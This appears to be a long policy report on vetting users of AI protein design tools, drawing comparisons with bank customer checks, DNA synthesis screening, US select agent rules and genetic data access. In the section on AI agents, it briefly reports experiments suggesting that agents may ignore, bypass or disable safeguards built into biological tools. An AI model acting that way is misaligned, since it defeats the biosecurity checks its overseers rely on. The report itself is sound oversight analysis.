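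A project for an April 2026 hackathon reviewed 18 US and UK laws, policies and guidance documents that might apply to protein design tools. It found none with an enforceable requirement that takes effect before someone tries to turn a design into a physical product. The project had no independent legal review, so a specialist might interpret some of the documents differently.

Experience testing language models will be only partly useful for testing biological design tools. Testers can ask any chatbot the same written questions, but one design tool may take a protein structure as input and another a DNA sequence, and their outputs vary just as much. Rivera doubts that a single set of tests could cover them all. He suggests measuring how much a tool helps a non-expert with a design task, possibly using stand-ins for hazardous molecules, and says researchers will need dedicated funding to develop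 such tests.

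## Checking who the user is

An access manager has to decide which applicants may use a tool that has been graded as risky. The most detailed proposals start with who the applicant is rather than what they want to design. They borrow from banks' know-your-customer checks, which establish a client's identity before the client can move money.

### Why proposals look at the user

Instead of checking who its users are, a host could screen what its model produces, usually by comparing each new sequence with known sequences from pathogens and toxins and blocking close matches. This works well for copies and near-copies. But a design tool can produce a protein that resembles no known pathogen or toxin sequence, and biologists cannot reliably predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do until someone makes and tests it. Screening can also block legitimate work, since vaccine researchers often use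 harmless pieces of dangerous viruses.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) concludes that keyword filters and output screening are poorly suited to biology. The February preprint proposed shifting oversight from the content to the user. The April journal version described user checks as a supplement to content inspection, with research institutions and hosts sharing the responsibility.

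The later version is easier to defend because output screening is improving. *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, by Able, Alexanian and colleagues, argues for screening DNA orders by what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening software can detect some sequences that AI has reformulated. A host that stopped screening outputs would lose an incomplete but useful check.

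The case for checking users also depends on the tool. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* distinguishes models that predict the structure of existing proteins from models that generate new sequences, which resemble known threats less. With a structure predictor, the user supplies the sequence, so a host can compare it with known pathogens before running the model. The host has less to compare when the tool is generative, so the user's identity matters more.

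A passport or a university email address shows who someone is but gives little evidence of what they intend. Marshall and colleagues list verifying intent among the unsolved problems of giving scientists special access, along with shared logins and faked credentials. Identity checks do make users traceable, which may deter people who fear getting caught and gives investigators somewhere to start if something goes wrong.

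### The checks NTI proposes

In their framework for NTI, Carter and Butchello combine their four risk levels with two ways of providing a tool.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model (code, data and weights) | Who may have hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
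| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, an applicant needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological tools. Software can check the contact details. An institutional email address is good evidence of the link, but the access manager can also consider a reasonable explanation or membership of a relevant group. If the institution is unfamiliar, the access manager looks for a website or other public information about it.

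When an applicant also needs a reason for access, the access manager checks their identity more thoroughly, for example through a video call or government identification. They then look for signs that the applicant belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, conference appearances or an employer with a relevant mission. Applicants may also have to complete training on preventing misuse, if a suitable course exists.

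At the strictest level, the access manager verifies the project itself. This could mean reading grant documents, confirming that an institution supports or oversees the work, or talking to a colleague who knows the plans.

The middle check is supposed to establish a reason for using the tool, but most of the suggested steps only establish who the applicant is and whether they are a scientist. A well-published virologist could therefore get hosted access to a level 4 tool without anyone reading a project plan. Carter and Butchello present the steps as guidance, so a cautious host could ask for more.

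They also want access managers to accept peer review, replication and further development as legitimate reasons for access wherever possible. Under that rule, a reviewer of the AlphaFold 3 paper would have had a good reason to ask for the code.

The framework is still largely untested. A month after it came out, Jaime Yassif of NTI wrote that the organisation would next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. The vaccine funder CEPI plans a similar arrangement for its own data and tools, with stricter verification for users of the riskier ones.

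### Why hosted users face lighter checks

Above level 1, hosted users face checks one step lighter than people who receive the full model. For example, a person must prove their identity and scientific standing to get the weights of the level 3 gene-therapy model, but needs only a verified contact address and an affiliation to use it through a website.

Carter and Butchello justify the difference by pointing to what a host can do after approving someone. It can count a user's queries, notice unusual patterns and ask heavy users for more information. If someone asks a general protein tool for designs related to a high-risk pathogen, the host can withhold the output and ask why. A developer that sends out the weights can make recipients of level 3 and 4 tools sign a licence that forbids them to pass the model on, but it may never learn that someone has broken the licence.

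The lighter checks are a reasonable trade if the host really does monitor its users. Carter and Butchello call for "appropriate oversight" but set no minimum, and they acknowledge that many of the monitoring methods are underdeveloped. A host could therefore adopt the lighter checks and keep records that nobody reads. An outside reviewer would need to see how many warnings the system raised, how quickly staff looked at them and what they did next.

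*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a way to check fewer people. The developer makes a model widely available but asks for proof of approval only when a user tries to access a dual-use ability, so a plant scientist might never have to provide it. But the developer has to recognise sensitive requests, which is easier when someone names a dangerous virus than when they ask for an unfamiliar protein.

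A developer also has to decide how long approval lasts. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful models, suggests that the developer or a third party could recheck users regularly, or end their access when they finish a particular task. NTI's list of checks includes no renewal date. A biologist could pass the checks because of a university post and still have access long after leaving it, so hosts should add a renewal date.

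### How Know Your Scientist works

Feldman and colleagues would have the applicant's institution make the first judgement. Their scheme has three tiers:

1. A university, company or other research institution vouches for its researchers and takes responsibility for vetting them.
2. The host screens the model's outputs, comparing them with known sequences and using software to estimate their function.
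3. The host monitors each user's behaviour over time and looks for activity that does not fit the research they declared.

Suppose a user who declared a project on industrial enzymes starts submitting proteins from human viruses. Each request might look harmless, but the change would stand out in the third tier. The user may simply have started a new project, so a person, rather than software, should ask about it and decide whether to suspend the account.

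Each tier is meant to catch the others' failures. An unfamiliar sequence might pass the output screen but still be part of a suspicious pattern, and a careless university might vouch for someone whose requests later raise concern. Hosts could start by changing their terms of service, without waiting for a new law.

An institution can check whether an applicant has a laboratory, a supervisor and a relevant project, and US institutions already control daily access to dangerous pathogens under federal rules. But a university also wants its scientists to have the best tools, and its endorsement is less reliable if it faces no consequences for vouching carelessly. A host could stop trusting an institution after one bad referral, which would encourage care but also punish colleagues who had done nothing wrong.

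Feldman and colleagues leave each host to decide which institutions to trust, how quickly to review applications and how appeals should work. Hosts do face different threats and have different resources, but a host could adopt all three tiers and still offer a refused scientist no independent review, which is also the main gap in OpenAI's rules for GPT-Rosalind.

### How far the bank comparison holds

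A bank identifies customers when they open accounts and checks higher-risk customers more closely. It then watches for transactions that do not fit what it knows about the customer and reports suspicious activity to the authorities. This approach is attractive for biology because a single protein sequence, like a single transfer, rarely reveals its purpose. Banks deal with this by looking at the customer and at patterns over time.

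Feldman and colleagues call this a proven model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which would apply similar checks to people who rent large amounts of computing power, also cites their "success in finance". But Feldman and colleagues give no figures for what the checks catch or cost, and the best-known estimates are discouraging. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Ronald Pol, writing in *Policy Design and Practice* in 2020, estimated that compliance cost more than a hundred times what authorities recovered.

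Both estimates are rough and measure only recovered money. They don't count criminals who avoided banks because of the checks, or investigations that succeeded because a bank had kept good records. Feldman and colleagues expect their proposal to help mainly through deterrence and traceability, so low recovery rates do not refute it. But the rates do show that an expensive, compulsory system can run for decades without stopping most of what it targets.

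Biology also differs from banking in ways that make the task harder. Money laundering is common, so banks and police have many past cases that show what suspicious behaviour looks like, while hosts of design tools have almost none. A launderer usually has to keep moving money, which gives a bank repeated chances to notice, but someone who downloads a model's weights needs access only once. Banks must also report suspicions by law, and regulators can fine them if they don't. A host that adopts Know Your Scientist voluntarily has no such duty, although a few participants in NTI's project suggested linking monitoring to law enforcement where warranted.

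Checking an applicant's background need not be expensive, though checking a project plan would take longer. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of checking whether customers for sensitive DNA orders were legitimate. Human screeners cost $14.04 per customer, or about 16 minutes' work at an assumed wage of $54 an hour. When the best AI model gathered the information and a person reviewed it, the cost fell to $1.18.

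In a test with 41 customer profiles, the best model passed 90% of the checks and the human screeners about 80%, according to a summary, *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026). Both failed enough checks that Acelas and colleagues want people to keep making the final decision. The screening missed more warning signs about email addresses for Chinese customers, largely because researchers in China more often use personal accounts. NTI's framework would also check email first, although email is better evidence in some countries than in others.

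### What happens to an independent researcher

Suppose a computational biologist left her university two years ago and now works alone. She has several publications but no employer or grant, and she wants to use the level 3 gene-therapy model.

To get hosted access under NTI's framework, an applicant without a university email address could easily pass the email and phone checks, but would have more trouble showing an affiliation. A reviewer might accept her membership of a scientific society or her work on an open-source project, since the guidance allows for groups as well as institutions, but software that looks only for a university email address would reject her.

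If she wants the weights, she also has to prove her identity and her place in the scientific community, which she can do with a passport, a video call and her publications. These additional checks suit her better than the basic one, but she has to pass them all. She would struggle most to get the weights of a level 4 tool, because the suggested evidence for a specific project is a grant, an institution's support or a colleague at the institution who can confirm the plans, and she has none of these.

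Under Know Your Scientist, she needs an institution to sponsor her. Her former university could do so, but it would take responsibility for someone it no longer employs or supervises, and it would gain little. If it agreed, she would face the same output screening and monitoring as everyone else. The monitoring might flag her more often if she moves between small projects, because her work would drift from the purpose she declared. If no institution agreed, she could not get access unless the host had created another route.

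NTI's framework gives her a better chance because a sympathetic reviewer can accept an explanation, but that flexibility would also help an impostor with a convincing story. A sponsor that had worked with her could judge her much better than a stranger on a video call, so the stricter scheme does provide some security, though it excludes some people. Both schemes would consider an individual, whereas OpenAI's main programme for GPT-Rosalind approves organisations.

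### How many refusals would be correct

If very few applicants are malicious, most of the people refused by even an accurate check will be legitimate users. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose 50,000 people apply to use a tool and five of them intend harm. If a check on applicants catches 80% of the malicious ones and wrongly refuses 2% of the legitimate ones, it will stop four of the five and refuse about 1,000 legitimate applicants. About one in 250 refusals would be correct.

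| Change to the example | Malicious applicants stopped | Legitimate applicants refused | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 250 |
| The check catches all five malicious applicants | 5 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| Wrong refusals fall from 2% to 0.2% | 4 | About 100 | 1 in 26 |
| Only 2,000 people need the check, including all five malicious applicants | 4 | About 40 | 1 in 11 |

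Catching every malicious applicant hardly changes the proportion of refusals that are wrong, because the 1,000 wrong refusals remain. Refusing fewer legitimate users by mistake helps much more, and so does checking fewer people. This is a good argument for grading tools by risk first and reserving the stricter checks for the riskiest.

A check can be worth having even if most of its refusals are wrong. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,000 scientists, who each lose $5,000 worth of work, or $5 million in all. If it also stops four malicious applicants, each representing $10 million of expected harm, it prevents $40 million of harm. But if an equivalent open tool cut that benefit by 90%, to $4 million, the check would cost more than it saved.

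By this calculation, a refused applicant is almost certainly innocent, so the access manager should treat a failed check as a reason to ask for more information, and should be slow to pass the person's name to anyone else. A second review would help, but it carries some risk. If it admitted 900 of the 1,000 legitimate applicants who had been refused and one of the four malicious ones, about one in 34 of the remaining refusals would be correct, but two attackers would have access instead of one.

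The rarity of attackers also affects how an outside body could judge the access manager. With five attackers among 50,000 applicants, a reviewer who read a few hundred files would probably find none, and the access manager might never learn who they were. Counting caught attackers would therefore reveal very little. An auditor would learn more by submitting test applications, some from real scientists with unusual careers and some from invented people with false credentials, and measuring how often the manager rejects the scientists and approves the invented people.

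### People the checks would miss

Feldman and colleagues concede that their scheme cannot control models with open weights, so it applies only if developers do not make their tools open source. This is a large exception, since most of the tools in the Global Risk Index's highest category were already fully open. Cloud companies that rent out computers to run these tools could also check users, but Chan and colleagues describe those checks as inconsistent.

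A well-resourced state could also set up a front institution to vouch for its people. Feldman and colleagues reply that financial investigators have found ways to detect actors who hide behind complicated ownership, but a convincing front may not need to be very complicated. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled orders from a fictitious organisation with no laboratory.

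Checks strict enough to stop a front company would also block honest newcomers. The young gene-therapy company in Nairobi looks much like a front because it has a recent website, few publications and no record with other suppliers. A host could tell them apart by visiting the premises or calling known collaborators, but that costs far more than a $14 background check. If the host instead rejects every unfamiliar institution, honest start-ups lose access too.

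Insiders are even harder to screen out, because a scientist with a real post and project can pass every check and do legitimate work while slowly testing what the system will allow. Monitoring might eventually reveal this, but Feldman and colleagues accept that careful, gradual misuse is difficult to detect and that no access system fully solves the problem. NTI's framework does no better against insiders, because it relies on the same signs of respectability.

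### When the user is an AI agent

All these checks depend on the person who passed them being the one who uses the tool, which may not be the case when a scientist works through an AI agent. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent evaluations in which agents completed initial tasks in selecting and operating several biological tools. If the scientist gives the agent her login, the host sees a verified user but does not know who or what is making each request.

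Agents also make behaviour harder to interpret. Thousands of queries overnight would be suspicious from a person but may be routine from an agent. An agent can divide a job among several tools, so each host sees only a small part of it. The Forum therefore recommends that agent developers monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions, including the tools it calls, the code it runs and the data it opens. For riskier work, it suggests additional authorisation, logging and human review. Safeguards inside the biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because experiments suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

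NTI's framework deals with AI agents only briefly. A few interviewees told Carter and Butchello that hosting a tool and making basic checks on its users could help keep out language models and other bots. Yet the framework requires no user checks for hosted tools at level 2, which includes its example of a large general protein or genome model. A developer could add an email check, but an agent with its own email account might pass it.

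Checking users is also harder when companies sell access through their own agents. If a host approves a software company that then offers a design assistant to 500 laboratories, the host has checked one customer, and only the company knows who the other users are. The host could require a separate credential for each agent, linked to a named person who must approve sensitive requests. That person would be answerable for what the agent did, but a scientist who has to approve hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them.

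## Lessons from DNA orders, dangerous pathogens and genetic data

Biologists already need approval to order some kinds of DNA, keep certain pathogens or study other people's genomes. For years, DNA suppliers wrote and applied their own rules. US law controls work with the most dangerous pathogens, and committees or database managers decide who sees sensitive genetic data. These systems are a closer comparison for access to design tools than banks' checks on customers, because they cover many of the scientists and institutions that use the tools.

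| System | Who decides | Who checks the decider | Penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA orders, industry code | The supplier | Nobody with legal power | None in law | In use since 2009, but applied unevenly |
| DNA orders, 2026 US policy | The supplier, with screening software that a federal agency has verified | The same federal agency | Buyers can lose federal funding | Not fully in force until October 2027 |
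| Dangerous pathogens in the US | Federal officials, after an FBI check | Courts and Congress's auditors | Fines, prison, suspension of the work | Strong enforcement powers, several serious lapses, higher research costs |
| Genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | A committee of NIH staff, or the All of Us programme | Mostly NIH itself | Loss of access | Clear standards; slower for committees than for All of Us |
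| GISAID, a virus database | GISAID's managers | No outside body with clear power to overrule them | Loss of access | Very wide sharing, bitter disputes over suspensions |

### How DNA suppliers policed themselves

Laboratories usually order the genes they need online from companies that make and ship the DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his check these orders. The supplier compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

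According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), DNA suppliers began using screening software in the mid-2000s, a few years after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. They did so partly to ensure that any government requirements would be well reasoned. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for leaving screening to industry because voluntary guidelines with government encouragement would work better than regulations, which take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology moves on.

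Five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. The consortium now has 36 member companies with about 80% of the global market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The US government issued its own guidance in 2010, which was also voluntary.

Voluntary screening therefore lasted, and the consortium grew. But its market share is a poor measure of security. Although most ordinary orders go to companies that have promised to screen, a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that screens badly or not at all. Companies outside the consortium don't have to follow its protocol.

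Membership does not prove that a company screens well, either. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* reports that suppliers' screening practices remain highly uneven and that there is no agreed way to verify them. This is consistent with the test in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders from a fictitious organisation. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The first target is a share of companies rather than sales, so a small supplier counts as much as a large one.

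### Whether competition weakened the code

Companies that screen have a cost disadvantage, which has probably grown. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed more or less fixed. Software handles most orders, but a possible match takes up a highly paid employee's time. A $14 customer check, about the cost with human screeners in the study by Acelas and colleagues, adds 1.4% to the cost of a $1,000 order and 14% to a $100 order.

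Screening also delays some orders and occasionally leads a supplier to refuse one. Gammack says that suppliers who skip screening may win the business. His company would benefit from a law requiring its competitors to screen, but the same complaint appears in the preamble to the new US policy. Nobody seems to have published how many orders suppliers lose because they screen.

The evidence suggests that competition limited the code but did not destroy it. Large suppliers kept their commitment for 17 years, perhaps because a disaster involving synthetic DNA would hurt all of them and because they expected regulation if they failed. But the code did not bring in every supplier or give customers a way to tell thorough screening from token screening. Developers of design tools could end up in the same position, with a respectable group of companies that vet their users and a larger group that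 does not.

### Turning the promise into a condition of funding

Under a White House policy issued in April 2024, scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that followed a new screening framework (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). But the government accepted suppliers' own claims that they followed it. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024), a scientist could comply by finding such a statement on the supplier's website.

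That purchasing rule was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also asked for penalties and for ways to cover buyers without federal funding.

The replacement came 15 months late, and in the meantime it was unclear which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues describe the order as countermanding the earlier requirements, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that the order did not explicitly rescind the framework, which was still on a government website. The previous administration's framework had barely taken effect when the order put it in doubt.

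On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the new policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what it requires:

- People with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers also have to check who is buying, report suspicious orders and store their records for eight years or longer.
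- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers' defences.

A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their laboratories order. The False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, also applies.

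This comes much closer to external accountability than the 2024 framework did. Suppliers still decide which customers to serve, but an outside agency can test how well they do it against a written standard. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy as calling the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. Endy also doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

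The policy does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal money. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy also leaves older benchtop machines in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects university biosafety officers to face a heavy new workload and thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a gap. Gronvall, who argued in 2019 for tying screening to federal funding, now warns that a policy about synthetic DNA does not cover other ways of altering a pathogen.

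### Bills that would cover every supplier

Congress could extend screening to private buyers. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene suppliers to screen orders and customers (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, joined him. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill covers all companies selling to US customers and provides for audits and adversarial testing, in which testers try to get past a supplier's checks. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197.

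Neither bill had become law by mid-November. NTI wants sponsors to merge them and hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. California's legislature has considered a state requirement, AB 1864, but Gammack warns that rules that differ from state to state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

The bills have unusually wide support. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, along with leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Mandatory screening would put little burden on the AI companies, since DNA makers would do it. The DNA makers' support is more significant because they were asking for a rule that would bind themselves as well as their competitors.

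A US law would still apply only within the United States, although Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep their American customers. An international screening standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it. Hopkins also lists regulatory capture as a danger, since the regulated companies could gain too much influence over the rules.

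### Where software differs from DNA

A DNA supplier can decide separately on each order. Similarly, the host of a design tool can inspect each query and refuse the next one. A developer who publishes a model's weights makes only one decision and cannot see how the model is used afterward, so later testing by an agency such as NIST would not help.

DNA suppliers can also add the cost of screening to their prices, and a rule about what federally funded scientists may buy directly affects their sales. A university laboratory that gives its model away can't recover costs through its price. Thirty-six companies account for most of the DNA market, whereas the 2025 count of AI-enabled biological tools found more than 1,100 across 76 countries. An agency could test the main DNA suppliers every year, but it could watch only a small group of high-risk tools as closely.

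### Dangerous pathogens under federal law

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Congress gave it most of its current powers in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, runs it jointly with the Department of Agriculture.

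Before it can start work, a laboratory must register with the programme, stating which agents it will hold, where, and for what purpose. It must also name a responsible official, who deals with the government on its behalf and must have the authority to make colleagues follow the rules. The FBI then checks everyone who will have access. Federal inspectors visit, sometimes without warning, and the laboratory must renew its registration at least every three years.

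The FBI mostly checks for legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or links to a terrorist organisation. These are much narrower than OpenAI's test of "clear public benefit", and a refused applicant can more easily show that the government made a mistake. A person who loses approval can appeal to the department and then go to court.

OpenAI also requires organisations that use GPT-Rosalind to name someone accountable for safety. This person's title is similar to that of a responsible official, but a responsible official works under federal rules and is subject to inspections, whereas OpenAI's contact answers to OpenAI and the customer's managers.

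Possessing a listed agent without registration can mean up to five years in prison, and the government can fine organisations or stop their work. In 2007 the CDC suspended all research on listed agents at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a worker had caught an infection in the laboratory. The university paid a $1 million penalty the following year. A small campaign group, rather than inspectors, discovered the problem by using Texas's public-records law, which would not have worked on a private company.

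Other failures show how much even a strict system can miss. In 2015 the US Army discovered that one of its registered laboratories had for years been shipping live anthrax in samples that were supposed to be dead. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, continued to work at a biodefence laboratory for years after the new law took effect. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. Background checks cannot easily identify a trusted insider who intends harm, whether that person works with pathogens or with design tools.

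The programme also has a conflict of interest. The departments that run it own some of the laboratories it regulates, and the US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2017 that it was not fully independent. The departments had reduced the problem by having agriculture officials lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories. Moving access decisions to a government agency therefore does not by itself make them impartial, especially if the agency uses or funds the tools concerned.

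### What the pathogen rules cost research

Researchers have measured the burden of these rules better than that of any access scheme for AI tools. In a 2010 *PNAS* paper, Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws changed, using the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* as a control.

They found no general collapse in research. More scientists entered the field, the number of papers rose, and work did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeping institutions. But each paper cost about two to five times as much in US research funding as before, and authors left the field faster than those in the control group.

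The increase in cost is hard to interpret because the government greatly expanded biodefence funding at the same time. Some of the money went into new laboratories and projects that would take years to produce papers. The rules probably caused part of the increase, but the study cannot determine how much. It does show why counting scientists or papers can fail to reveal a loss of efficiency.

The study also could not estimate the value of material that scientists gave up. In another 2010 paper, Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale described laboratories responding to the regulations by destroying collections of microbes, including strains that may have been irreplaceable. A small academic group facing strict rules for a biological model might similarly withdraw it, and users would lose a tool that a better-funded group could have kept available.

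### Why a list of pathogens is easier to enforce

The programme works from a list of named organisms and toxins, which officials must review at least every two years. A scientist can look up an organism and know whether the rules apply. There is no equivalent list for design tools, and the proposed grades still depend heavily on judgement.

Even the pathogen list becomes less useful as biotechnology advances. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2010 that nobody could reliably predict from a DNA sequence alone whether an organism would have the dangerous properties that justify listing it. Design tools worsen this problem because they can produce sequences that belong to no named organism.

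The other main difference is that possession of a model is harder to control. Pathogens can multiply, so an inspector cannot simply count vials, but keeping and growing them still takes a laboratory that someone can visit. Copies of a model's weights fit on an ordinary drive. A law against unregistered possession might work for a model that only ten companies held. If thousands of people had already downloaded the model, the law would turn many harmless users into offenders, and most of the copies might be in other countries.

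### Committees that approve each project

Genetic databases differ in that the people at risk are those whose data they hold. NIH stores much of this data in an archive called dbGaP. To request individual-level data, a researcher describes a project, and an official at the researcher's institution signs the request. A data access committee of NIH staff then checks the proposal against what participants agreed to. For example, if participants consented only to diabetes research, the committee should refuse a study of intelligence.

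The participants' consent gives the committee a standard that it did not write and cannot relax to gain more users. Someone reviewing a refusal can compare the proposal with the consent terms. A researcher who breaks the terms can lose access and face professional consequences. In 2009 a Yale team withdrew a paper from *PNAS* because it had used data from the archive before an agreed embargo ended.

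Committees elsewhere can be less independent. In the European Genome-phenome Archive, the researchers or institutions that deposited a dataset usually appoint the committee that controls access to it. Its members know the data well, but they may be judging a rival's application. A developer who decides whether a competitor may use its model has the same conflict of interest.

The secure computing environments that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data would reduce how much a committee has to trust an applicant. Some secure environments for health records already publish a log of every job run on the real data, so outsiders can see what users are doing without seeing the records. Organizations that host biological tools could publish similar logs, although companies would object if the entries revealed their drug projects.

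AI weakens this protection because a model can retain information from its training data. Someone who cannot copy the records might still train a model on them and export its weights. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want these environments to block the export of raw weights for models trained on the most hazardous data. Large training jobs would also need much more computing power than these systems usually provide.

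The comparison with genetic data is weakest on how to decide which applications to approve, the question that matters most for design tools. A data committee can check whether a project fits a consent form, but nobody has written a comparable standard for which protein designs are acceptable. Without one, a committee would have to judge danger for itself, and two committees might reach different decisions on the same application.

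### Approving a person once

All of Us, an NIH programme that collects health and genetic data from people across the United States, uses the kind of passport that Rivera describes instead of a committee decision for each project. Once their institution has signed an agreement, researchers verify their identity, complete training and accept a code of conduct. They work on the data inside the programme's cloud system, and a public directory lists their projects. A review board can examine projects that raise concern, and the programme can withdraw access.

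This system is much quicker for a scientist who often changes research direction. According to the programme's own account, published in *Nature* in 2024, researchers typically met all the requirements within about a day of starting registration. Getting an institution to sign in the first place can take much longer.

The passport moves most of the scrutiny from before the work to after it. That is reasonable when the data stay in a controlled environment and the programme can stop a project. A similar passport would suit hosted design tools for the same reasons, but it would give little protection if holders could download the weights of the riskiest models.

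Access rules based on country also let officials exclude large groups at once. In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries from its controlled-access data repositories. Whatever the security case for the ban, a scientist at one of those institutions could not gain access by submitting a better project. An individual appeal would not help either, because the decision was not about that scientist.

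### Disputes over GISAID

GISAID began in 2008 as a database for influenza sequences and became the world's main collection of COVID-19 genomes. Anyone with an account can use it for free, but users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and not pass the sequences on. Open archives such as GenBank do not have these conditions.

GISAID's restrictions helped increase the supply of data. Many laboratories, particularly in poorer countries, feared that wealthier groups would download their sequences and publish first. GISAID gave them some protection, and they uploaded millions of genomes. Restricting access can therefore increase sharing, and developers who fear losing credit might release more under similar terms.

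Problems arose over who enforced the terms. In March 2023 an international group found sequences from the Wuhan market where many early COVID-19 cases had occurred. The Chinese scientists who had collected the samples later had the data removed from view. When the international group published an analysis, GISAID accused its members of breaking the rules and temporarily suspended their access. The group denied breaking the rules and said it had tried to work with the Chinese scientists.

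The following month, *Science* published an investigation in which other scientists said they had lost access without a clear explanation, and some said they were afraid to criticise GISAID in public. The reporters also struggled to find out who governed the organisation. GISAID defended its conduct. Outsiders could not easily settle these disputes because GISAID wrote the terms, interpreted them and imposed the penalties. Scientists who depended on the data had no independent body to turn to.

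GISAID's disputes show how much harm an unreviewed suspension can cause when users have no good alternative. A mistaken refusal by any one developer of design tools is less serious, because most of these tools have substitutes. GISAID's rules mainly protect credit for scientific work, so its disputes do not show how well a similar system would prevent biological misuse.

A proposal by Feldman and colleagues would remove this protection. They suggest that hosts share a list of people and institutions that have lost access, because a host may hesitate to exclude a customer who could move to a competitor. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* proposes a related network for DNA suppliers to share information. Shared lists would make justified exclusions much more effective, but they would also spread one host's mistake to every other tool, so anyone on the list would need a prompt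 way to challenge the original decision.

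## Independent bodies that could make or review access decisions

An outside body could check applicants and grant or refuse access itself, or the developer could keep making the decisions while an outside body hears appeals and audits the results. Giving the decisions to an outside body removes the developer's conflict of interest, but somebody must pay that body to handle every application. Review is much cheaper, but it works only if the developer opens its records and accepts the findings.

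### How IBBIS controls access to a Microsoft study

One outside body already grants access to sensitive material, though the material comes from a single study and is not a widely used design tool. In that study, published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern in ways that DNA suppliers' screening software sometimes missed. The team worked confidentially with suppliers on a fix and waited until it was in wide use before publishing. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, nobody had made the redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knew how many would be toxic.

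The team still had to decide how much detail to publish. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a consultation with government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy specialists. Some wanted full publication so that other scientists could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted to hold back anything that might help an attacker. *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study.

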